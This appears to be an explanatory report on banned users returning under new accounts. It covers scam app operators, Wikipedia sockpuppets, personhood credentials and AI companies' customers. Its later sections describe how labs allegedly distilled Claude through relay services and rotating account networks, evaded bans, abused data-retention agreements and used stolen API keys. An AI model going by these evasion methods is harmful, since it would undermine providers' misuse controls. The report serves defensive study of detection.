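Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, which monitors technology companies, blames Meta's financial incentives. She told Indicator that Meta could stop the adverts before they run, but would then lose revenue that it keeps if it removes them later. Meta said that criminals keep adapting their tactics. That is surely true of some of them, but it is a weak explanation for the 5,909.

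### Why tests of app classifiers mislead

Churn can also inflate a classifier's test results when its developers split their data at random. They normally collect apps they know to be good or bad, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. A random split will put apps from the same operator in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 scam apps from 50 operators, with 20 apps each, and a random 80% go into training. Almost every test app will then share an operator with apps in the training data, and often the same code under a different icon. The classifier can do well just by recognizing those 50 operators. Say it catches 95% of new apps from operators in the training data and 50% of apps from other operators. Recall on the test set will be 95%. If 40% of next month's scam apps come from unfamiliar operators, recall on that month's apps will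 be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

Testers can fix this by putting all of an operator's apps on the same side of the split, but they need to know which apps belong together, and an operator who churns hides that. If the 20 apps came from 20 developer accounts, splitting by account can still put them on both sides. Testers first have to link the accounts through shared code, signing keys or payment details, and any link they miss will inflate the score.

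The 95% is still informative, because known operators do come back and a store needs to catch them too. Reporting the two rates separately makes sense, since the first measures how well the classifier recognises returning operators and the second how well it recognises scams.

Ignoring when apps appeared causes a related error. A random split can train a classifier on apps from December and test it on apps from the previous March, but a classifier in real use can't train on future apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured the effect in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They retested two well-known malware detectors: Drebin, which looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine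 precision and recall and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

| Detector | Random split | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Both columns use the same apps and detectors and differ only in the order of training and testing. That change reduced two apparently strong detectors to a mediocre one and a poor one.

*TESSERACT* sets two further conditions for a fair test. The good and bad apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware. For example, a detector might catch 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If half the test apps are malicious, 99% of the apps it flags are malicious. If only one in a hundred is, that share drops to 48%, and the rest are good apps whose developers would be wrongly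 accused.

Haque and colleagues (2025) assembled *LAMDA*, a dataset of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and found that standard detectors still get worse as apps get newer. It is unclear how much of this is due to churn, because Android itself also changes, honest developers adopt new tools, and new kinds of malware appear. *LAMDA* groups malicious apps into 1,380 families by type of malware, and one family can have many operators. A study that tested detectors separately on familiar and unfamiliar operators, in chronological order, would be much more informative for a screener, but it would probably need an app store's private account data.

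### Android developer verification

Google's main response to returning developers is to make them prove who they are. It already required this on Google Play, and in August 2025 it announced that it would extend the requirement to apps that people get elsewhere, including by sideloading (downloading them from a website). The rule applies on certified Android devices, which Google has approved to ship with its own apps.

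A developer must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload a government identity document. A company also needs a verified website and a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from the data firm Dun & Bradstreet. The developer then registers each app's package name and proves possession of its signing key, the secret that lets a phone check that an update comes from the same source as the original app. An operator can create new package names and keys for free, but this rule ties each one to a verified person or company.

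The first phase of Android developer verification began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The worldwide expansion starts in January 2027 and will eventually cover every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

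In November 2025, Google compared removing malicious apps to whack-a-mole, because operators can produce new ones instantly. It said that requiring operators to use a real identity would make attacks harder and more expensive to repeat. Verification should also make it easier to link accounts, since one person's documents would turn up behind several of them.

Many independent developers object. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open-source apps, warned in September 2025 that the plan would end the project in its current form. F-Droid compiles many of its apps from public source code and signs them itself. It said it could not make hundreds of volunteer authors register with Google, and that registering the apps in its own name would take control of them away from their authors. It also pointed out that Google Play has hosted plenty of malware despite its checks. Some developers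 have more personal reasons to stay anonymous, such as writing privacy tools in a country that punishes people for it.

Google replied that it would verify developers' identities without reviewing what their apps contain. That answers the fear that Google would censor apps for their content, but Google could still shut a developer out of nearly all Android phones by withdrawing one registration. A developer shut out by mistake couldn't start again under another name, and the complaints Shoemaker has collected about Apple suggest that such mistakes happen.

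Google also made two concessions. Students and hobbyists can get an account without full verification if they distribute apps to only a few devices, a limit Google later set at 20. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through an "advanced flow", which, as Google described it in March 2026, requires them to turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. Opposition continued after these changes. Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the company is pressing on despite numerous objections.

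The one-day wait should work against a caller who claims that the victim's bank account is under attack and that they must install an app immediately. It will do much less against the method Google described in its suit against Sun and Cheung, where the scammer builds a friendship first and can easily wait another day. The hobbyist account's twenty-device limit has a similar gap. It makes the account useless to somebody who earns a few cents per download, but a scammer can take far more from a single phone. One SkypeWallet user lost more than $75,000 that way. Much will depend on how well Google stops the same person from repeatedly opening hobbyist accounts.

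### Early evidence, and accounts for hire

The new rules have been in force for only two months, and no before-and-after figures for the four countries seem to have appeared. The best evidence so far comes from Google Play, where Google says verification, along with its testing and pre-review requirements, has made entry harder for bad developers. The fall from 333,000 terminated accounts to 80,000 fits that explanation. But verification may also have pushed some operators out of the store and into sideloading, which is Google's reason for extending the rule. Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025, about twice the 13 million it reported for 2024, though better scanning could account for part of that rise.

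An operator who can't pass verification can use the account of someone who has. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky found Google Play developer accounts on sale for $60 to $200. That is far more than the few cents it costs to confirm a fake social media account, but tiny compared with the losses in Google's suit. The current checks were introduced later and have presumably raised the price.

*Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit filed against Meta in May, alleges that some of the company's approved business partners helped scammers rent "clean" advertising accounts, and that when Meta flagged or banned one, the scammer rented another. The same method could also be used against AI companies that ask customers for identity documents, because nothing about it is specific to advertising.

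Verification shifts risk onto the person who lends a name to a scammer. That person can be identified, banned and perhaps prosecuted, and the name is usable only until Google bans it. To return, the scammer must then persuade someone else to lend a name. That may not take much in a poor country, or among people who don't understand what they are agreeing to.

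## Banned users who open new accounts

Wikipedia doesn't make its editors give personal details, because being identified could end some editors' careers or put them in danger. A banned editor can therefore return under a new username within minutes, and the volunteer moderators may have little except behaviour to identify them by. Niverthi and colleagues did the first data-driven study of how banned editors return and how well software can recognise them.

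### How the researchers found returning editors

Wikipedia keeps records of sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person secretly runs alongside others, but it keeps no list of people who came back after a ban. By March 2021 its moderators had confirmed 19,395 groups of sockpuppets. Some groups overlapped, and merging those left 18,707.

Within each group, the researchers paired an account that moderators had banned with a newer one only if the older account was the last to be banned before the newer one opened, and the newer one was the next to open after that ban. This rule prevents one ban from counting five times when the banned user opens five new accounts. It produced 32,661 pairs, and keeping only the first from each group left 8,551. Fewer than half of the groups contained a return after a ban, but those that did averaged nearly four.

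The researchers then gave classifiers three tasks. They drew the comparison accounts from the same days or weeks, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by learning when evasion was common.

| Task | Comparison accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the owner will return | Accounts banned within seven days whose owners are not known to have returned | AUC 0.78 |
| Detect a returning editor after three edits | Harmless accounts opened within a day of the new one | AUC 0.85 |
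| Match a returning editor to their banned account | About 49 other recently banned accounts | Mean reciprocal rank 0.97 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

For the matching task, the classifier ranks the banned accounts from most to least likely match. It scores 1 if the right account comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. A classifier that put the right account first in 94 of 100 cases and second in the other six would score 0.97. But the task was easier than a moderator's, because the list was short and always contained the right account.

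### What returning editors do

Banned editors who later returned had been harder to spot the first time. Their original accounts lasted a median of 18 days before the ban, compared with four hours for other banned accounts. They had made 15 edits on seven pages, compared with three edits on one page for the others. They also swore less. Most of the power to predict a return came from the editors' record of edits, which gave an AUC of 0.72 by itself. Their language added little, and the dates of their accounts added nothing.

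The median wait before opening a new account was just under five days. Moderators then banned the new account after three and a half days and six edits. An editor who repeated that cycle would have an unbanned account on Wikipedia about 42% of the time. Most of these people presumably earn nothing from it, so the break-even rule applies only loosely, but a new account is free and takes only a few minutes to open.

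About 32% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones. Their owners chose usernames less similar to their old ones and cut down on swearing, but they returned to the same pages slightly more than the editors whom moderators caught sooner. They had come back for those pages, so for a moderator, the choice of pages is a more persistent trait than tone.

### Evaders nobody caught

Every new account in the data is one that moderators noticed, linked to an earlier account and banned. Anyone who returned with new interests and behaved well would be missing, and their account might even be among the "harmless" ones in the comparison group.

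The results therefore show how well software can identify the evaders whom moderators caught. If moderators often recognise evaders by the pages they edit, page choice will look like a reliable sign in the data, even if many others escape detection by avoiding their old pages.

Many evaders could be going undetected. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit, whose moderators identified only 10% of evaders. If a detector caught 80% of evaders like that 10%, but 20% of the rest, a study based on known cases would report a recall of 80%, while recall across all evaders would be 26%.

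### Why most alarms would be false

Evaders are also a small share of new accounts, so a good detector can have the same trouble with false alarms as a detector of rare malicious apps. Suppose one new account in 1,000 belongs to an evader, and a detector catches 80% of evaders while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent newcomers. That accuracy is generous, since a classifier that good would normally have an AUC above 0.87, higher than the classifier in the Wikipedia study reached after three edits.

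A million new accounts would include 1,000 evaders, and the detector would catch 800 of them. It would also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 innocent newcomers, so only about 1.6% of the accounts it flagged would belong to evaders. The AUC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare evaders are.

If a service banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban 62 innocent people for each evader. Some of those innocent people would open new accounts, which would make them ban evaders under the rules and make the detector's original flags look correct.

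For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%. Checking fewer people is usually easier. The shares of evaders in this table are invented, but they show how much more accurate the same detector's alarms become when something else has already narrowed the group it checks.

| Accounts checked | Share who are evaders | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
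| All new accounts | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| New accounts active on a page that evaders often target | 1 in 100 | 14% |
| New accounts that other users have reported | 1 in 10 | 64% |

Even 64% is too low for automatic bans, but it is good enough to decide which accounts a moderator should look at first.

The Wikipedia classifier compared each new account with one banned account, but a moderator who doesn't know whom to suspect must compare each new account with many, which makes false matches more likely. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, an innocent newcomer compared with 50 banned accounts has a 92% chance of matching at least one.

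Niverthi and colleagues say that moderators should not punish anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion. They want tools that detect evasion to support human moderators in egregious cases, and they warn that strict automation makes it harder for newcomers to join.

### Linking accounts by what people write

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tested whether software could link a person's accounts by their writing. The software learned from the short comments that one account left with its edits, then tried to pick out edits by the same person's other accounts. These accounts were active at the same time, but linking successive accounts poses the same problem. A single account rarely supplies enough text to learn from, so they first trained a model on about 12,000 past investigations to help it adapt quickly to a new one.

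Of the edits the software flagged, 69% came from sockpuppets, and it caught 71% of all sockpuppet edits in the test. About a third of the test edits came from sockpuppets, far more than in real life, so flagging edits at random would have been right 34% of the time. The results imply that the software wrongly flagged roughly one innocent edit in six. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the software can't replace human investigations but could add evidence to them.

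Large language models do much better when they have more text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split each Reddit user's comment history into two parts with a one-year gap between them, as if the person had abandoned one account and later opened another.

1. A language model read each half and listed the details that might identify its author, such as interests and personal circumstances.
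2. For each of 5,000 earlier halves, a search picked the 15 most similar lists from a pool of 10,000 later halves.
3. A language model chose the best match among the 15.
4. Another model compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them by plausibility, so that the researchers could keep only the most convincing.

The system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. An older method, which compared the forums where people had posted, matched almost nobody.

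Everyone in that test had a match to find. If only a share *π* of accounts has one, precision depends on three rates. The system correctly matches a share *t* of the accounts that have a match and gives a wrong answer for a share *m* of them. It also gives an answer, necessarily wrong, for a share *f* of the accounts that have no match. Precision is then

*πt* / (*πt* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Lermen and colleagues report that a simpler version, without the fourth step, has a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That would largely solve the base-rate problem for the few people it catches, but the evidence is weak. By the formula, that precision requires an *f* of no more than about one in a million, and the test included only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true *f* could plausibly be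 as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

The Reddit users were also not trying to hide, and many had left hundreds of comments, while the median returning editor on Wikipedia made six edits before the next ban. In a separate test on film discussions, recall at 90% precision was 3% when a user's two profiles had one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more. This kind of linking therefore works better on someone who has been back for months than on someone who returned yesterday.

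A platform that used it against banned users could also unmask people who have good reasons to keep accounts separate, including whistleblowers and survivors of abuse.

### When a machine rewrites the text

A banned user can ask a language model to rewrite everything they post. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that three such models all pulled personal narratives towards a similar style and made them vary less. This weakens writing style as a trait because the returning user sounds less like their old self. Innocent people who use the same models also sound more like each other, which should produce more false matches. Raszewski and De Kock name rewriting as a threat to their method but didn't test it.

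*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) is more encouraging for moderators. It found that a model told to write like a particular person did not get past software that checks authorship. But a banned user only needs to hide their own style, which is probably easier than imitating someone else's.

Rewriting a text doesn't change its subject matter. Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on what people say, and an editor who returns to push the same claim about the same village will stand out in any style. Neither method seems to have been tested on people who were deliberately hiding both their style and their subject matter.

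Social connections may be harder to disguise. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, point out that generative AI can produce a convincing profile and posts, but other people decide whether to accept a friend request. However, a new account has few connections to examine, and the data for training detectors that rely on connections are poor. One well-known method treated any account deleted after a certain period as fake, although real people also close their accounts.

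### What a new account costs

Many linking methods work only if people use an account more than once. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) describe software that first finds products whose ratings have shifted suspiciously, then checks which accounts repeatedly rated those products. To test it, they added the same fake ratings to historical Amazon data several times, spreading them over fewer accounts each time. The AUC for picking out the fake accounts was 0.50, no better than chance, with the least account reuse and 0.80 with the most.

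Guo and colleagues say their method isn't meant for operators whose identities are effectively free. The price of an account therefore affects both whether abuse is profitable and how easily a service can link the account. An operator who spends $5 on each account has more reason to keep using it than one who spends ten cents and can throw it away.

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* introduced in *Science* in December 2025. The index covers only the text-message confirmations that vendors sell, so a finished account with friends and a history would cost more.

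According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers found 17 vendors and selected the ten with the most web traffic. Four of the ten supply the index's prices at any one time, and the other six are in reserve. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
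| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Australia, like Japan, is expensive because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. Prices elsewhere are low partly because one SIM card can confirm accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, so what they charge for other platforms is mostly profit. Maleki and colleagues described the same amortization, but here the vendor does it and many buyers share the savings.

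The cheapest phone numbers are virtual ones, which companies buy by the thousand for business use. Many platforms recognise and block them, which explains much of the gap between vendors' success rates. If a vendor gives no refunds and its ten-cent codes work 21% of the time, each working code costs about 48 cents on average.

WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are expensive because they are tied to a phone number that other users can see, so somebody who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers attribute this to demand from influence campaigns. They found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another without most readers noticing.

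One country's rules on phone numbers have limited effect. Japan's rules make Japanese numbers expensive, but they don't protect a platform that lets people in Japan sign up with a Russian number. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to legislate against SIM farms. When Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling Russian confirmations that September but kept selling those from other countries.

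### Personhood credentials

Phone numbers are poor identifiers for enforcing bans because one person can have hundreds. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that services use a scarcer identifier, the personhood credential, which is a modern form of Friedman and Resnick's once-only identifiers. The credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

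1. A person proves to an issuer, such as a government, that they exist and have not had a credential from it before. The evidence could be a passport, a tax number or a biometric scan. The issuer puts a credential on their phone.
2. When they join a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. The service knows the person only by a pseudonym that no other service sees.
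3. If they try to join the same service again, it can tell that somebody has already used this credential there. If it banned that person, it can refuse.

The service doesn't have to guess from someone's writing whether they have used it before. Because each service sees a different pseudonym, services can't use the credential to trace a person between them, even if they and the issuer compare records.

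Adler and colleagues would allow each person one credential per issuer, and they want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single institution. If a service accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential, a person could return twice after the first ban, far fewer times than phone numbers allow.

The limit also depends on how issuers replace lost credentials. An honest person who loses a phone needs a new credential quickly, but a banned person could falsely report a loss to get around the ban. Adler and colleagues recognise that easier replacement weakens the limit.

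People could also sell or rent their credentials, as some already do with developer accounts. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire or asking holders to prove themselves again from time to time. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes a design that gives each person a fixed number of identities per site in each period, so anyone who rents one out has one fewer to use. Renting is still possible, though, and someone who never visits the site loses nothing by it.

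### Privacy and exclusion

Many people could not easily get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They respond that issuers need not rely on government-issued documents and that services can keep basic functions open to everyone. But banned users can also return to any functions that don't require a credential, so a service can strictly enforce bans only on the functions it reserves for credential holders.

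Technical requirements also exclude people. The *Clear Human Web* design relies on the European Union's digital identity wallet, which leaves out residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device. *ShadowPath* (2026), which covers how to check that a credential is still valid, warns that weak devices or unreliable connections could delay or exclude people.

Part of the privacy objection is that people may speak less freely if they fear that a credential connects their posts to their name, even if the cryptography prevents this. The cryptography also doesn't prevent every leak. *ShadowPath* notes that keeping a credential's status up to date can expose network addresses and timing, and websites can still track people through their browsers. It may also be easy to link a person's pseudonyms by comparing what they write under each one, even if no service can link them through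 the credential.

Adler and colleagues answer that the alternative may be worse. If AI-driven deception overwhelms other defences, services could start demanding passports, which reveal far more than a personhood credential. This is a good argument against passport checks, but a weaker argument for requiring credentials on services such as Wikipedia, which now ask for neither.

Whoever issues credentials also gains power over the people who need them, and a hostile government could refuse them to dissidents. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its design would let a state cut off a person's supply of new identities by revoking the wallet identity behind them, which no single platform can do today. Having several issuers helps only if services accept credentials from the others.

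Finally, like any once-only identifier, a credential leaves someone banned by mistake with no way back except an appeal. In online age checks, a credential cannot force a platform to offer one. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026) argues, in discussing these checks, that institutions owe people they wrongly exclude an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

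### Where deployment stands

Parts of the system exist. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant government example. World ID, a private system, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not enrolled before. Some governments restricted Worldcoin, the project behind it, over its data collection, and later lifted some of those restrictions.

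It is harder to make sure that the person using a credential is still the one who enrolled. *BioBind* (2026) reports that World ID has a face check that runs on the user's phone, but that its specifications for re-authenticating people through a cloud service were still drafts on 31 October 2026. No service seems to have published figures on how many banned users such credentials keep out.

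## Customers of AI companies who return after a ban

Companies that sell access to AI models know far more about their customers than Wikipedia's moderators know about editors, because customers usually have to pay and every request passes through the company's own systems. But the account holder is often not the person asking the questions, and a ban only closes the account.

### What an AI company sees

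A company typically collects an email address, a phone number and payment details when a customer signs up. With each request, it also receives the prompt, the network address, the time and some metadata, such as which software sent the request.

The company uses this information to look for people who want help with weapons, hacking or fraud, for payments with stolen cards, and for customers in places it doesn't serve. It also looks for distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading companies forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. A distiller's prompts may be harmless, so their content alone is rarely enough to identify one.

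AI companies can't always review a customer's past requests, because they have agreed not to keep some business customers' requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that researchers tied to hostile states have evaded its controls by methods that include abusing such agreements.

### Three labs and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three labs targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools.

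Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through relays, which are resellers that pool AI accounts and forward other people's requests through them. Anthropic calls the networks of accounts behind these services "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, which makes it a Sybil attack as well as a case of churn. If Anthropic banned 100 of those accounts in a day, the network would lose half a percent of its capacity until it replaced them.

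Anthropic linked the accounts through traits that persisted across them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the lab. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic also matched the lab's public product plans. Other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own services.

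MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Two further disclosures concerned Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. Allegations in September were much larger, according to the radio station WDEZ.

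| Disclosure | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| June 2026 (22 April to 5 June) | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| September 2026 (May to July) | Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 | see below |

The June campaign lasted 45 days, so the average account made about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer can easily exceed that in an hour with an AI coding tool, which sends a new request for each step of a task. Some accounts were used more heavily. Anthropic says Moonshot had "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

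In September, Anthropic said Alibaba's traffic had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If both numbers refer to the same day, the accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges each, more than 30 times the daily average in June. An individual subscriber with that much traffic would stand out, but a business customer might not.

The June and September figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from new distillation and how much from better detection. App stores' ban counts have the same problem.

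### Why one account gives little away

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send a similar prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

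Suppose 300 accounts send 30,000 such prompts between them. At 100 each, no account would exceed any sensible limit on volume. A classifier would also miss the campaign, whether it was run on single prompts or on everything from one account, because each prompt is a reasonable request and each account looks like a customer interested in data analysis. The company can detect the campaign only by comparing the accounts and noticing that 300 customers have the same interest and use nearly the same wording. Šamárek and Martinek made a similar argument about journals.

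Comparing accounts can cast suspicion on honest people. Students working on the same assignment, or customers who bought the same app, may send almost identical prompts. A second shared trait, such as a payment card, makes it much more likely that the accounts belong to the same customer.

Some of the methods alleged in September would leave less repetition to detect. According to WDEZ, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot allegedly showed those answers to customers as if they came from its Kimi chatbot. Customers ask about many subjects, so their conversations lack the narrow focus that Anthropic described in February as a hallmark of distillation.

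Labs also buy saved conversations from resellers, including relays that secretly record their customers' exchanges. A lab that only buys these conversations has no account for Anthropic to ban.

### The relay market

Chinese resellers of access to American AI models operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell such access. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

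The best count comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet infrastructure. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). One business may run many of these servers.

The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and even the largest hosting company could remove only about 11% of them. Sales of malicious domains are much more concentrated.

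More than 99% of those first 10,867 relay servers ran one of two freely available programs, both published by the same developer. Shared software can help a scanner find relays, but it doesn't show which ones have the same owner, much as a shared website template is weak evidence that two journals have the same owner.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru's researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the relay customers' prompts or confirm distillation. Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio, because coding tools often resend long files with each request and get back only a few changed lines.

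Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found that the ten cheapest charged 94% to 98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan (about $60), or about 2 cents per dollar of usage. Lenhard gives 13 cents, apparently because he didn't convert the yuan into dollars. In a ZDNet Korea column, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓*, 안 (2026) puts the price at about 10% of the official one.

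Relays can charge so little partly because they may not have paid full price themselves. Anthropic says they use stolen cards and stolen API keys, and Team Cymru found that account sellers exploit promotional offers. Relay software can also turn a subscription into API access, so a flat monthly fee may cover usage that would cost much more at API prices. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that sellers may misrepresent their products, so some customers may not get what they paid for.

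An account's value to a relay depends more on how much usage it supplies before the ban than on how many days it lasts. If a relay sells usage at 5% of the official price, and an account supplies $200 of usage before the AI company closes it, the relay earns $10. Replacing the account is then worthwhile if a new one costs less than $10. If the company limits new accounts to $20 of usage, the relay earns only $1 from each. That would still cover the ten-cent phone confirmations common on social platforms, but not much more.

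### How a relay hides its customers

A relay gives each customer one of its own keys. When the customer sends a request, the relay passes it on from one of its pooled accounts and returns the answer. The AI company sees the relay's account, payment details and network address, and only the relay's operator knows which customer sent the request.

Checking the account holder more carefully doesn't solve this. An account may belong to a real person with a valid passport, a working card and a home in a permitted country, and still carry requests from strangers who buy access through a relay. If the company bans the account, the relay moves its customers to another one, and they may never notice. The relay pays to replace banned accounts and spreads the cost across its customers.

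One of Anthropic's cases shows how customers who return after a ban complicate screening. Someone spent about an hour using Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic used shared login proxies to connect the account to an account farm it had already banned.

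That link identified the relay as a returning operator but did not identify the applicant, who could submit the next application through a different relay. The account's history also mixed the activity of a dozen people. If one customer in twelve is dangerous and all twelve are equally active, about 8% of the account's traffic is dangerous, and a classifier that scores whole accounts may let the account pass. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, makes the same point about mixed traffic.

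An AI company can't ban every account that forwards other people's requests, because many legitimate businesses forward them too. A firm that builds a homework app on Claude, for instance, sends Anthropic questions from thousands of students. Anthropic and OpenAI let such firms attach a pseudonymous code to each user's requests. The AI company can then trace abuse to one user without punishing the others, but a dishonest account holder can make up the codes.

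Relays also serve operators who are hiding from other companies. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Resellers supplied and rotated the studio's access to AI models. The studio also concealed its identity from Apple and Google by varying the apps' code to defeat the checks that app stores use to link related apps.

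An extortion group stole API keys from companies it had hacked and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter sign-up checks would not have stopped this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer, and banning that customer would have punished a victim.

### The official warning and the case for the accused

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of US AI models. MeriTalk reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had extracted billions of tokens (small chunks of text) since at least late 2024. Their targets included Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese government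 probably knew about the distillation.

The accused labs have said little, though there is a reasonable case to make for them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June.

Even the agencies acknowledged that distillation is a common technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Fortune (2026) observed in February that the line between an attack and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic is also in an awkward position to complain, because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books.

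The figures also come from an interested party. Anthropic competes with these labs and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It has not published the metadata it used to match accounts to labs, so outsiders can't check the matches. The agencies' support makes the general accusation more credible, but they may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

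Even if every count is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the February total, but they could still be valuable if DeepSeek chose them well, for example by having Claude grade answers from DeepSeek's own model, as Anthropic says it did.

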